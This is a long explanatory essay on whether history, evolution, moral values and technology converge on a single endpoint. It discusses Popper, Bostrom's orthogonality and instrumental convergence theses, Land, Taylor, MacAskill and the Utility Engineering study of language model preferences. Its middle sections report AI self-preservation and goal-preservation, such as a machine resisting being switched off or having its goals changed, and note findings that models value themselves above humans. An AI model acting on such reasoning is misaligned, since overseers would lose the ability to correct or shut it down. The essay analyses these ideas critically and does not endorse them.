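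An endpoint could be like the bottom of a bowl, where a marble settles without anyone intending it to. Even if everything ends up in one place, that doesn't show it was meant to. There may also be several low points, in which case where the marble stops depends on where it starts. And someone who dislikes where the marble would settle can tilt the bowl to change it.

Teilhard's argument requires a real goal that draws history toward it. If Omega doesn't already exist, nothing draws the noosphere toward it, and he has only a trend toward complexity. Wright's argument requires only that history tend toward one outcome, whether or not anything aims at it. A *First Things* review of his book *Nonzero* calls his view a "fully naturalized teleology" and contrasts it with Teilhard's and Hegel's, which it describes as invoking quasi-mystical elements. Wright does suspect that history has some larger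 purpose, and he compares its direction to the programme in a poppy seed's DNA. But he admits that this is speculative, and the gains from cooperation would be just as large without it.

Kurzweil's feedback doesn't need a goal either, but it doesn't give the process a stable state to settle into. Exponential growth has no natural stopping place, so Kurzweil needs a further argument that it ends in a lasting final state. When Kelly writes about what technology "wants," he means its tendencies, and his argument needs only those.

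Effective accelerationism is harder to classify. Its physics describes only a tendency, yet the *Notes* urge people to follow the "will of the universe". *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that nature has also tended towards infant death, which nobody thinks we should respect. It adds that if people can choose whether to follow the universe's tendency, that tendency can't be very strong. Someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. An accelerationist could reply that a weak tendency is still worth following if it leads to a good result. But the case for acceleration would then depend on the result being good, which thermodynamics can't show.

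### How strong is the thermodynamic push?

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who worked on how matter organises itself when an outside source keeps supplying it with energy. He started from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Suppose a system in contact with a heat bath can go from state A to state B. In simplified form, Crooks's relation says

P(A → B) / P(B → A) = e^ΔS

where P(B → A) is the probability of the same process running backwards and ΔS is the entropy produced on the way, in suitable units. A process that produces a lot of entropy is very unlikely to reverse. This is why billiard balls slow down and stop on the cloth, and why nobody has seen the warmth in the cloth gather itself up and set them moving again.

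The *Notes* need something more. They have to compare two destinations, such as a lifeless planet and a planet with a civilisation, and show that the one which produces more entropy is likelier. Writing the relation once for B and once for C, and dividing one by the other, gives

P(A → B) / P(A → C) = e^(ΔS_B − ΔS_C) × P(B → A) / P(C → A)

The first factor favours the destination that produces more entropy. If B produces 5 units more than C, this factor is about 148. But the second factor depends on how easily each process can reverse. If B is a thousand times less likely than C to go back to A, then C is nearly seven times as likely as B, even though it produces less entropy. Nobody knows how to calculate the second factor for anything as complicated as a living cell, so nobody can say that the first factor outweighs it there.

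England said much the same in a 2015 paper that one of the LessWrong commenters quotes. He wrote that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", so we can't assume that a system will dissipate energy ever faster.

The result is also hard to apply to the whole universe, which, as far as anyone knows, has no heat bath outside it. And if making entropy were the universe's aim, intelligent life would be a strange way to do it, because black holes contain far more entropy than a civilisation could produce. The LessWrong essay describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and stops two modest black holes from merging, to protect an inhabited system nearby. Stopping that one merger would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could make in three trillion years.

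### Popper on trends and laws

The other accounts rely more on history than on physics. Their best-known critic is the philosopher Karl Popper, who dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in inexorable laws of historical destiny. By "historicism" he meant the view that the social sciences should discover such laws and use them to predict the course of history. One of his arguments concerns the difference between a law and a trend:

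1. To explain or predict an event, we need general laws and also particular facts about the situation, which Popper calls initial conditions.
2. A law holds whenever its conditions are met. A trend is a description of what has happened over some period, and it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it do.
3. Those conditions can change.
4. So a trend on its own gives no grounds for an unconditional prediction.

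In Popper's example, a thread breaks when someone hangs a two-pound weight on it. It is a law that threads of that kind can carry at most one pound, but it doesn't follow that this thread was destined to break, since somebody had to hang the weight. The trend Marx described toward the accumulation of means of production also depends on conditions, and Popper would not expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he accuses historicists of being unable to imagine "a change in the conditions of change".

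Such a condition is easy to miss in a growth curve. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year indefinitely. Another also starts at 1 and grows at almost the same rate at first, but levels off as it nears a ceiling of 1,000. After five years the first has reached 32 and the second 31, so slightly noisy measurements could not distinguish them. After ten years they have reached 1,024 and about 506. After fifteen, the first is above 32,000 and the second is still below 1,000. To predict this from the first five years of data, we would have needed to know whether there was a ceiling.

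Popper also pointed out that the history of life on Earth, like the history of human society, is a single process. Watching one caterpillar grow, however carefully, will not tell us that it will become a butterfly. We know what caterpillars become because people have watched many of them. The same is true of Wright's poppy seed and of the puppy that Wendt compared to the system of states, but nobody has watched many civilisations develop.

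### Popper on the growth of knowledge

Popper's other argument does not depend on trends:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.

The second step rests on a simple thought, though it sounds dogmatic. If you could work out today exactly what physicists will discover in 2090, you would have made the discovery today. A society can't predict its own future discoveries, however clever its forecasters are, because they are part of the society whose knowledge they are trying to predict.

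Popper's argument should worry anyone who predicts the future of technology, since technology depends on knowledge more directly than almost anything else. But its conclusion goes further than its premises. A forecaster who cannot predict what scientists will discover may still have good reason to expect cheaper ways to store electricity. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a prediction of this sort, because it covers capabilities rather than particular devices. Popper accepted that his argument rules out social predictions only to the extent that new knowledge could affect the outcome.

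### What defenders of long trends reply

Some critics think Popper refuted a view that hardly anyone holds. In his 1959 essay *Historical Laws*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse says he repeatedly stopped while reading Popper's book to ask who had actually maintained what Popper was "so efficiently destroying". Marx is the obvious candidate, but an article in Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx only pointed to tendencies, in which case Popper was wrong to call him a historicist. Wright also says that the destiny he describes is not literally inevitable. These replies work, but they concede Popper's main point. A tendency that can fail doesn't make human choices irrelevant, especially if those choices can help make it fail.

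A stronger reply is that a trend with a known cause deserves more trust than one that has only been observed. Popper accepted that some trends can be explained, and that these last as long as their conditions do. Wright offers an explanation, so the question is whether its conditions will last. One condition is that people keep needing one another. According to the notes on his 2003 lecture, Wright thinks that doing business with foreigners makes us more willing to see them as human. His example is that Americans who once wanted to bomb Japan now want Japanese minivans. If some group could make everything it wanted without anyone else's help, it would lose this reason to cooperate with outsiders and treat them well.

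Kurzweil replies similarly. He traces the falling cost of computation through several technologies, from electromechanical machines and vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and argues that whenever one approached its limits, another took over. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on any particular device, though it still depends on people who want faster computers and can pay for them. His argument is weaker when he extends the trend back to the beginning of evolution, because it then depends on which events count as milestones. People know much more about recent events than distant ones, so a list of milestones tends to look more crowded toward the present even if nothing is speeding up.

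Wright can also dispute the claim that history has run only once. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas off from Asia, and Tasmania from Australia, and in his lecture he treats the separated populations as natural experiments. Farming, cities and states appeared in the Americas without help from Europe or Asia. This is evidence that these stages don't depend on one lucky inventor, and it is much stronger evidence than a single history could provide. But it covers only the early stages. The scientific revolution happened once, and a reviewer in The Christian Century calls the claim that it was inevitable "immensely contentious". There has also been only one attempt to organise a whole planet, and it isn't finished.

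### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Wright makes a similar claim about biology, that evolution was very likely to produce highly intelligent life given enough time. Our own existence is weak evidence for this, as Bostrom explains in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). However rarely evolution produces intelligent beings, any who ask the question will find that it did so on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because the evidence depends on there being someone to observe it.

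Suppose that the universe contains 10^20 habitable planets, an estimate quoted by Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, and for simplicity that life starts on all of them. If one in ten goes on to produce intelligent beings, there will be 10^19 planets with someone on them to wonder how they got there. If only one in a billion does, there will still be 10^11. In both cases, everyone who wonders will look back on billions of years in which their ancestors never died out. Because both hypotheses predict that we would find such a record, finding it gives us little reason to prefer either. (This assumes a universe large enough for intelligent life to appear somewhere in either case. Some philosophers also think that our existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers, and they would not accept the argument as it stands.)

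The same bias affects predictions about survival. *Observer selection effects*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that 99.9 per cent of all species have gone extinct, while our ancestors survived at least five mass extinctions. We would not exist if they had died out, so their survival is no reason to expect the same luck in future.

Other evidence avoids some of the bias. Crows and octopuses are not our ancestors and became fairly clever separately from us, which suggests that evolution can produce some intelligence more than once. In 1997, Bostrom also argued that the step from humanlike apes to civilised humans took only about two million years, less than we should expect if it had been very improbable. He was much less sure about earlier steps, such as the appearance of complex cells, and thought that one of them might be extremely unlikely.

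We have seen no sign of other civilisations, which is a further reason for doubt. If intelligent beings reliably appeared, survived and spread through space, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought an advanced civilisation might, some should have reached us by now or at least been visible. Robin Hanson infers that at least one step between a habitable planet and a civilisation that colonises space almost always fails, and he calls this the "Great Filter". Either the step is behind us and evolution seldom produces minds like ours, or it is ahead and such minds seldom get much further. Advanced civilisations might also be common but choose not to expand, in which case expansion through space is not the endpoint either.

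### What evolution could take away

Even if evolution had been certain to produce us, it might not preserve what we value about ourselves. Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian view", after the optimistic tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*, for the belief that evolution's past success gives us good reason to expect more. He describes two ways evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent systems and still end badly.

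In one scenario, people can copy human minds into computers and edit them. A mind might hand arithmetic to a specialised program that does it better, and then do the same with planning, conversation and eventually everything else. Competition rewards the minds that hand over the most. The result might be an immensely productive economy in which nobody is conscious.

The *Notes* tell readers not to worry about such "zombie" intelligence, because it would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. But they give no reason to think that consciousness is efficient. In the extracts from *Nonzero*, Wright says that on the mainstream scientific view subjective experience "doesn't *do* anything", and evolution can't select for something that has no effects. Consciousness might survive anyway if, as the philosopher David Chalmers has suggested, it automatically accompanies certain kinds of information processing.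 Otherwise, it will survive only if it does something useful that nothing else could do more efficiently.

In Bostrom's other scenario, the survivors are conscious but have given up most of what makes life enjoyable. He suggests that humour, music, dancing and play may have evolved partly as ways of showing off qualities that are hard to fake. If people could prove their abilities more easily, for instance by letting others inspect their minds directly, those who stopped dancing would have more time to work. Even a small advantage in growth would eventually make the workers a majority if it lasted. If 99 per cent of a population spends part of its income on enjoyment and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other 1 per cent does nothing but work and grows by 3 per cent, the workers outnumber the rest after about 470 years. After 1,000 years, those who enjoy themselves make up less than 1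 per cent of the population. They could still be numerous and happy as long as there was room for everyone, but once resources ran short, they would have to compete with the workers.

Neither scenario is a forecast, because both require long, unrestrained competition, and happy, conscious minds may also turn out to do the best work. But the scenarios show why "it is good" doesn't follow from "evolution favours it". The *Notes* cite a version of Fisher's theorem in which a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. Fitness here means success at leaving descendants, so a population can become fitter without becoming better in any other way.

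Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards, for example by taxing ways of life that crowd out everything of value and subsidising those that preserve it. He argues that under certain conditions this would take global coordination, perhaps through a singleton, because competitors could escape any rule that covered only some of them. The *Notes* reject such control on the grounds that no planner can understand a system as chaotic as a civilisation and that corruption at the top would spread downward. These are serious objections to giving anyone so much power, but they don't show that unrestrained competition would turn out well, and even a clumsy tax might be an improvement if it would turn out badly.

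## Would all sufficiently advanced minds want the same thing?

A single kind of mind could inherit the future through agreement as well as through competition. Mathematicians who have never met all conclude that there is no largest prime number. If moral questions have answers too, every mind clever enough to find them might come to want the same things, whatever it wanted at first, which would be an endpoint of values.

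The argument for it has three premises:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and they settle which outcomes are best.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. Any mind that discovered them would want to act on them more than it wanted anything else.
4. So all sufficiently intelligent minds would want the same outcomes.

Premise 1 is a strong form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. People who accept it can say that humans still disagree because moral questions are very hard. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. A much better thinker might soon settle questions that have divided philosophers for centuries, as premise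 2 requires. Premise 3 draws on the thought that moral beliefs motivate people in a way that beliefs about the weather don't. Someone who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong usually feels some pressure to stop. But premise 3 requires far more than some pressure, and plenty of people feel it and keep eating meat.

If the argument is right, political order may also have a single endpoint, since Bostrom counts a convergence of values as one way for a singleton to form without anyone having to seize power. It would also matter much less who built the first superintelligence, or what they wanted from it, because it would reach the right goals on its own.

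### Why Yudkowsky thought doubt made no difference

Yudkowsky once believed roughly this. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), which he wrote two months before his exchange with Bostrom, he recalled being sure that "the Powers will be ethical". The Powers were the minds that would exist after the Singularity, and he had assumed their ethics meant that he would survive and become one of them. He was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". If advanced minds do converge on the moral truth, that is good for humans only if the moral truth favors human survival.

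He had also come to accept that life might have no meaning at all. Yet he wrote that these probabilities could vary between 0 and 90 per cent without much affecting his dedication to the Singularity. His reason was an argument from the year before, which he later reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences:

1. Either life has meaning or it doesn't.
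2. If it doesn't, every outcome has a utility of zero, so this possibility "cancels out" when we compare our options.
3. So we should act as if life has a meaning, even though we don't know what it is.
4. Humans are still arguing about what it is, so the problem is probably too hard for them.
5. So we should build a superintelligence to solve it.

His answer to anyone who feared that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity was that either this would be the right thing to do, or there was no right thing to do, in which case there was no reason not to build it.

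Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't trust his memory of the details, but the 1998 message confirms that he recommended the same course whether or not life had meaning. The cancelling step is easy to check. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and let *G* be how much better it is to build the superintelligence than not to, if life does have meaning. Then the expected advantage of building is

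*p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pG*

A smaller *p* makes this number smaller but can't turn it from positive to negative. This is correct as far as it goes, because the possibility that all outcomes are equally good favours no choice over any other. Yudkowsky later noticed that the step would work just as well if every outcome had a utility of 100. He had been thinking of utility as something outcomes contain, when all that matters is how the outcomes compare.

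His more serious mistake was to think of "should" as pure compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. Without noticing, he had assumed that whatever could compel every mind was also what humans mean by "right". That assumption is premise 3, and he had built it into his definition of "should". It made him overlook a third possibility, that some outcomes really are better than others and a superintelligence doesn't care.

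Some invented numbers show how much this matters:

| What the world is like | Probability | Advantage of building |
|---|---|---|
| Things matter, and any superintelligence will care | 50% | +100 |
| Nothing matters | 30% | 0 |
| Things matter, but the superintelligence won't care | 20% | −1,000 |

Building is the better choice if we consider only the first two rows, but including the third makes its expected advantage 50 + 0 − 200, or −150. The third row also defeats his answer to people who feared extinction, because in that world wiping out humanity would be wrong and the machine would do it anyway.

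Yudkowsky thinks he missed this partly because the cancelling step seemed to make it unnecessary to define "intelligence" and "meaning" carefully. He was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but didn't look as hard for them in his own.

He changed his mind slowly. By 2001 he favoured designs known to be friendly to humans, but only as a precaution, because he still wasn't sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. As he tells it in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), a science-fiction story he was trying to write finally convinced him. Its plot involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without thought or evolution. He already knew of two processes that produce unlikely outcomes, human intelligence and natural selection, and this third one led him to ask what they had in common. He concluded that each narrows the future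 to a small range of possibilities, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

On this view, an intelligent machine contains a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. If you replace only the utility function, the machine will pursue different outcomes just as skilfully. Yudkowsky then realized that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers and stored energy, with nothing to use them for.

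One reader objected at the time that many minds, including his own, don't work like this, and that nobody had shown that minds become optimisers of this kind when they modify themselves. That is a fair objection to the picture as a theory of all minds. But the claim that *every* sufficiently intelligent mind would want the same thing is false if some minds could be built this way.

### Any goal, but similar means

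In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this thought into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and it could be as odd as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

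Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He suggests that we find this hard to believe because all the intelligent beings we know are so alike. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were almost identical compared with the whole range of possible minds.

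The orthogonality thesis can be true even if premise 1 is true. David Hume held that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what is good, can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, premise 3 fails. But Bostrom thinks the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might believe the moral truth and be motivated by it, but have some other desire strong enough to override that motivation, in which case premise 3 still fails. Or an agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would move it, perhaps because it lacks some faculty that people need to grasp moral truths fully, much as a brilliant physicist can be tone-deaf. In that case, premise 2 fails.

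A realist may object that Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out moral understanding. He admits that some philosophers use "rationality" for something richer. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute this, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom's definition suits his purpose of predicting what powerful systems will do, because a system with superhuman planning skill would be powerful whether or not Parfit would call it rational.

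In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. He considers both physically possible agents and theoretical ones such as AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives, then slide to the much bolder claim that intelligence and motives have almost nothing to do with each other. The modest claim shows that advanced minds needn't all agree, but not that the ones people build will disagree, since those might inherit similar goals from similar makers.

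Bostrom's other thesis predicts some convergence. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which builds on work by Stephen Omohundro, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The sand-counter can't count if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own life. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi has the same reason, and both could also use more electricity and faster computers.

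These shared means don't lead to shared ends, and they give the two machines something to fight over. If both want the same power station, neither benefits from the other wanting it. One of the shared means also helps keep their ends different: each machine has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. The sand-counter, for example, can predict that less sand would get counted if it cared about pi instead.

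Bostrom lists some exceptions, in which an agent might do better by changing its final goals, such as when others can inspect them. For example, others may refuse to make a deal with an agent until it adopts keeping its promises as a final goal. Many different minds could come to value honesty this way, and that would be real convergence on an end. But their other final goals could still differ, so one might count grains of sand while another calculates digits of pi.

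### Could intelligence itself be the goal?

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks this distinction between means and ends is a mistake. In his view, self-preservation, efficiency and the acquisition of resources are the only real ends, because nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating things that began as means. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, contrasts this with a more traditional view that a society pursuing wealth for its own sake has reversed means and ends. Land thinks such reversals are how ends come about. Since intelligence is the means that improves all other means, he expects intelligence that seeks to increase itself to defeat everything else. Values would then have an endpoint without any moral truth, and humans would have no assurance of benefiting from it.

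Land also has an argument that doesn't depend on competition. People who write about AI often imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he can foresee the result and doesn't want it. Land imagines a different pill, which would make Gandhi much more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land asks whether Gandhi trusts anything more than intelligence to tell him what to do, since he would already be relying on thought if he considered carefully whether to refuse.

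This shows that Gandhi values thinking, but not that he should value nothing else. He also needs to breathe while he decides, and that doesn't make breathing the only thing he should value. He also has options besides taking or refusing the pill, such as looking for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first working out which changes to his values he would welcome.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the competitive argument more carefully. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it argues that keeping such a goal would put the machine at a disadvantage. The machine would have to preserve the idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, go on valuing paperclips after learning that this goal was an accident of its training,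 and fend off rivals without this burden. The essay predicts that minds that value intelligence for its own sake would eventually outcompete it.

It offers humans as weak evidence. Our ancestors evolved desires that helped them leave descendants, but some of those descendants use contraception, become monks or neglect the rest of their lives for chess. An urge to explore the next valley became an urge to map the early universe. These examples show that goals can change a great deal as minds become more capable. But the monks and chess players didn't converge on a single goal, and few of them would say that the point of their lives was greater intelligence.

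The main reply to Land is that a paperclip maximiser can also seek intelligence, as a means. It would study physics and build better computers for as long as that led to more paperclips, so in a contest it would behave very much like a rival that sought intelligence for its own sake. The essay accepts this but argues that keeping the goal would eventually put the machine at a disadvantage, and how soon depends on how much the goal slowed its growth. If the goal cut its annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, the machine would take about 700 years to fall to half the size of a rival that started level. One side could win the contest before then.

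The essay calls this possibility "the real crux". It answers that a winner could never relax, because it would need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. That is true, but the winner could need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. Another reader pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-changing machines might outcompete brilliant ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us to rule everything, and would lose if they were.

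Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the institute Yudkowsky founded, takes a middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She rejects the idea that final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases, because the standard theories of ideal reasoning allow two perfect reasoners to have different utility functions and to give different probabilities to claims that no evidence could test. But she also denies that goals are independent of intelligence, because values depend on a picture of the world, and learning changes that picture. For example, a child whose greatest wish is to please Father Christmas can't keep that goal unchanged once she learns he isn't real. She might transfer it to her parents or to generosity in general, or drop it, and the facts alone don't determine which.

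Taylor also argues that it isn't always clear which part of a mind is its values. Suppose an agent thinks two states of the world, A and B, are equally likely. An action would gain it 6 units in A and lose it 4 in B, so the expected gain is (½ × 6) − (½ × 4) = 1. A second agent thinks A is twice as likely as B but cares only half as much about what happens in A, so its expected gain is (⅔ × 3) − (⅓ × 4) = ⅔. The second agent's expected gain is two-thirds of the first's for every action, so the two always make the same choices. Nobody could tell from their behaviour whether they differ in beliefs, values or both. Collecting evidence about A and B should make their beliefs converge and reveal the difference in their values, but if they can't collect any, their beliefs may never converge.

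If Taylor is right, greater intelligence would change what minds want without making them all want the same thing. A reader replied that people would then have as much reason as ever to care which values a superintelligence ends up with. Taylor disagreed. She thinks human values won't survive so many changes in understanding, so people have less influence over the result than they suppose. But she accepts that what people do could still matter enormously.

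### How much agreement would a very good future need?

Even if minds don't all converge, humans might agree closely enough to make the future go well. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what this would take, assuming from earlier work that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. For agreement to lead to one of those futures, most people with power would have to converge on the correct moral view and be strongly motivated to act on it. They would also have to want whatever is best, even if it differed from what they now believe is best. Someone who fights poverty because she thinks it best, but would continue even if she learned that something else was better, doesn't have this motive.

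Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this kind of agreement is likely, though a surprising number of people who read their early drafts thought it so likely that even a global dictator would probably reach a very good future. People with different moral views do agree today about the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to fill the galaxy with undifferentiated bliss, which would horrify the second. People with different values can make similar choices while their options are limited, but their choices could diverge widely as technology lets them do more.

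Past moral progress doesn't reassure them much either. People who judge history by modern values are bound to think it has moved toward the truth. Some of that progress also happened because mistreated groups protested and organised, which the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day can't do.

Their main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, the correct view may well strike most people as alien, and they might learn it without caring, which is an objection to premise 3. If believing it would force them to care, they might prefer not to find out, as people sometimes avoid hearing about charities. That is an objection to premise 2. If premise 1 is false and there are no moral truths, nothing would lead people who start with different values to converge. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are most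 valuable, including many that nobody has ever had.

Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes, but politicians tend to choose advisers who already share their outlook, and other people might choose AI advisers the same way. Greater wealth may not help much either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 50 billion dollars a year, roughly 6 per cent of what they could give without reducing their fortunes.

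These doubts depend heavily on the target being narrow. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best one, rough agreement would be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume the target is narrow but still see some hope, because people who disagree can trade. For instance, those who want a comfortable, familiar utopia could have the Milky Way, and a minority with grander plans could have the other galaxies. Such bargains could fail if a few people held all the power, or if some groups threatened to create things that others hate. After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from below 1 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent of what it could be.

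Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which of three worlds people should plan for: one where hardly any minds converge, one where humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, and one where many humans, aliens and AIs all converge. They find the human-only case less plausible than people tend to think, because a shared human nature seems too weak to guide everyone to such a small target. Something in the world itself would have to guide them, and it would probably guide other minds too. They recommend acting mostly as if broad convergence is true, since the future would then be worth more and an ordinary person could do more to improve it.

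This resembles Yudkowsky's cancelling step because it also gives most weight to the worlds where morality motivates every mind. But Yudkowsky left out the worlds without convergence, which would have changed his conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill include them and estimate what someone could achieve there. They calculate that a person who increased her share of the world's power a hundredfold would gain only about a millionth of the value that total power could bring. In a world with broad convergence and a 10 per cent chance of a flourishing future, she could do as much by raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000. Their conclusion could change if these estimates are wrong.

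### What AI systems seem to prefer

Researchers can now test some of these questions on machines. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model many pairs and told it to choose A or B, asking each question in both orders so that a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent rather than seem to have strong preferences.

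They then tried to describe each model's choices with a utility function. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility seems to vary from one answer to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. If *x* has an average of 2, *y* has an average of 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

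Larger models had clearer preferences and contradicted themselves less. One sign of contradiction is a cycle, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent.

Two minds can both be perfectly consistent and still want different things, as a sadist and a saint do. But Mazeika and colleagues also report that the models' utilities become more alike with scale, as a believer in convergence would hope. The shared values are less encouraging, since the researchers found cases in which models valued themselves above humans despite their developers' efforts to control what they say. That would be surprising if greater intelligence were leading these models to the moral truth.

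A much simpler explanation for the similarity is that developers train large language models on overlapping collections of human writing, then adjust them with similar methods to please similar customers. If 23 students learn from the same textbook, the best of them will give the most similar answers, even where the book is wrong. So the 23 models aren't 23 independent tests of where intelligence leads. Wright's comparison of early societies in the Americas and Eurasia was better evidence of convergence, because those societies had developed separately for thousands of years. In Bostrom's terms, the models all come from one small corner of the space of possible minds, close to humans. Their similarity is little evidence of what a mind would want if it had learned from different data or been built for a goal such as counting sand.

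The answers are also limited evidence, because a model that prefers one description to another in a forced choice might act differently when carrying out a task, or decline to choose if it could. Models with different designs that learned from entirely separate material would provide stronger evidence. If they all abandoned the values in their training for the same unfamiliar ones, and acted on them, common origins would no longer explain the agreement. The 2026 essay in defence of Land lists results that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their original training targets as their understanding of the world changes.

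Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model stood in for a varied group of citizens. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to situations that weren't in its training. At least for models like these, the values they end up with still depend partly on what people decide to teach them.

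## Does technology follow a fixed course whatever people choose?

Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's values by retraining it, but on one view people had little choice about building such a model in the first place. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever people choose now. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they expect machines to do virtually every job eventually, which would be an endpoint of capability. Their argument is a strong form of technological determinism, the family of views on which technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it.

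### The stream and the valley

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than a ship's captain who picks a destination. They argue that banning some technologies and promoting others only delays the outcome.

Barnett and colleagues begin with the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or light a street with electricity before someone had learned to generate it. They call this web of dependencies the "tech tree", and they think people discover it rather than design it.

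Their evidence is that people who have never met keep inventing the same things. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through the mixture. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US patent office for almost identical telephones. Whole societies seem to converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, streets laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one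 efficient solution.

They know people have held some technologies back. But they think nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do much the same job, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think the real test is whether people can forgo a technology that quickly gives its users an overwhelming economic or military advantage. They believe people can't, and they expect full automation to be such a technology.

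So the argument has two parts, which need different evidence. Simultaneous discovery is relevant to whether somebody will find a technology. But a society could in principle find a technology and not use it, and whether people use it depends on competition.

Dependencies also restrict the order of inventions less than a tech tree suggests. If none depended on another, people could invent lenses, the telescope, the generator and the electric lamp in 24 different orders. If lenses must come before telescopes and generators before lamps, 6 orders remain. With ten such pairs, or twenty inventions, there are still more than two quadrillion. Real inventions depend on one another in more complicated ways, which rules out many more orders, but plenty of important pairs have no dependency between them. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago remarks that nobody needs bigger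 arrows to build bigger shields. If people always make the bigger arrows first, something other than the tech tree must explain it.

### Counting inventions that people made twice

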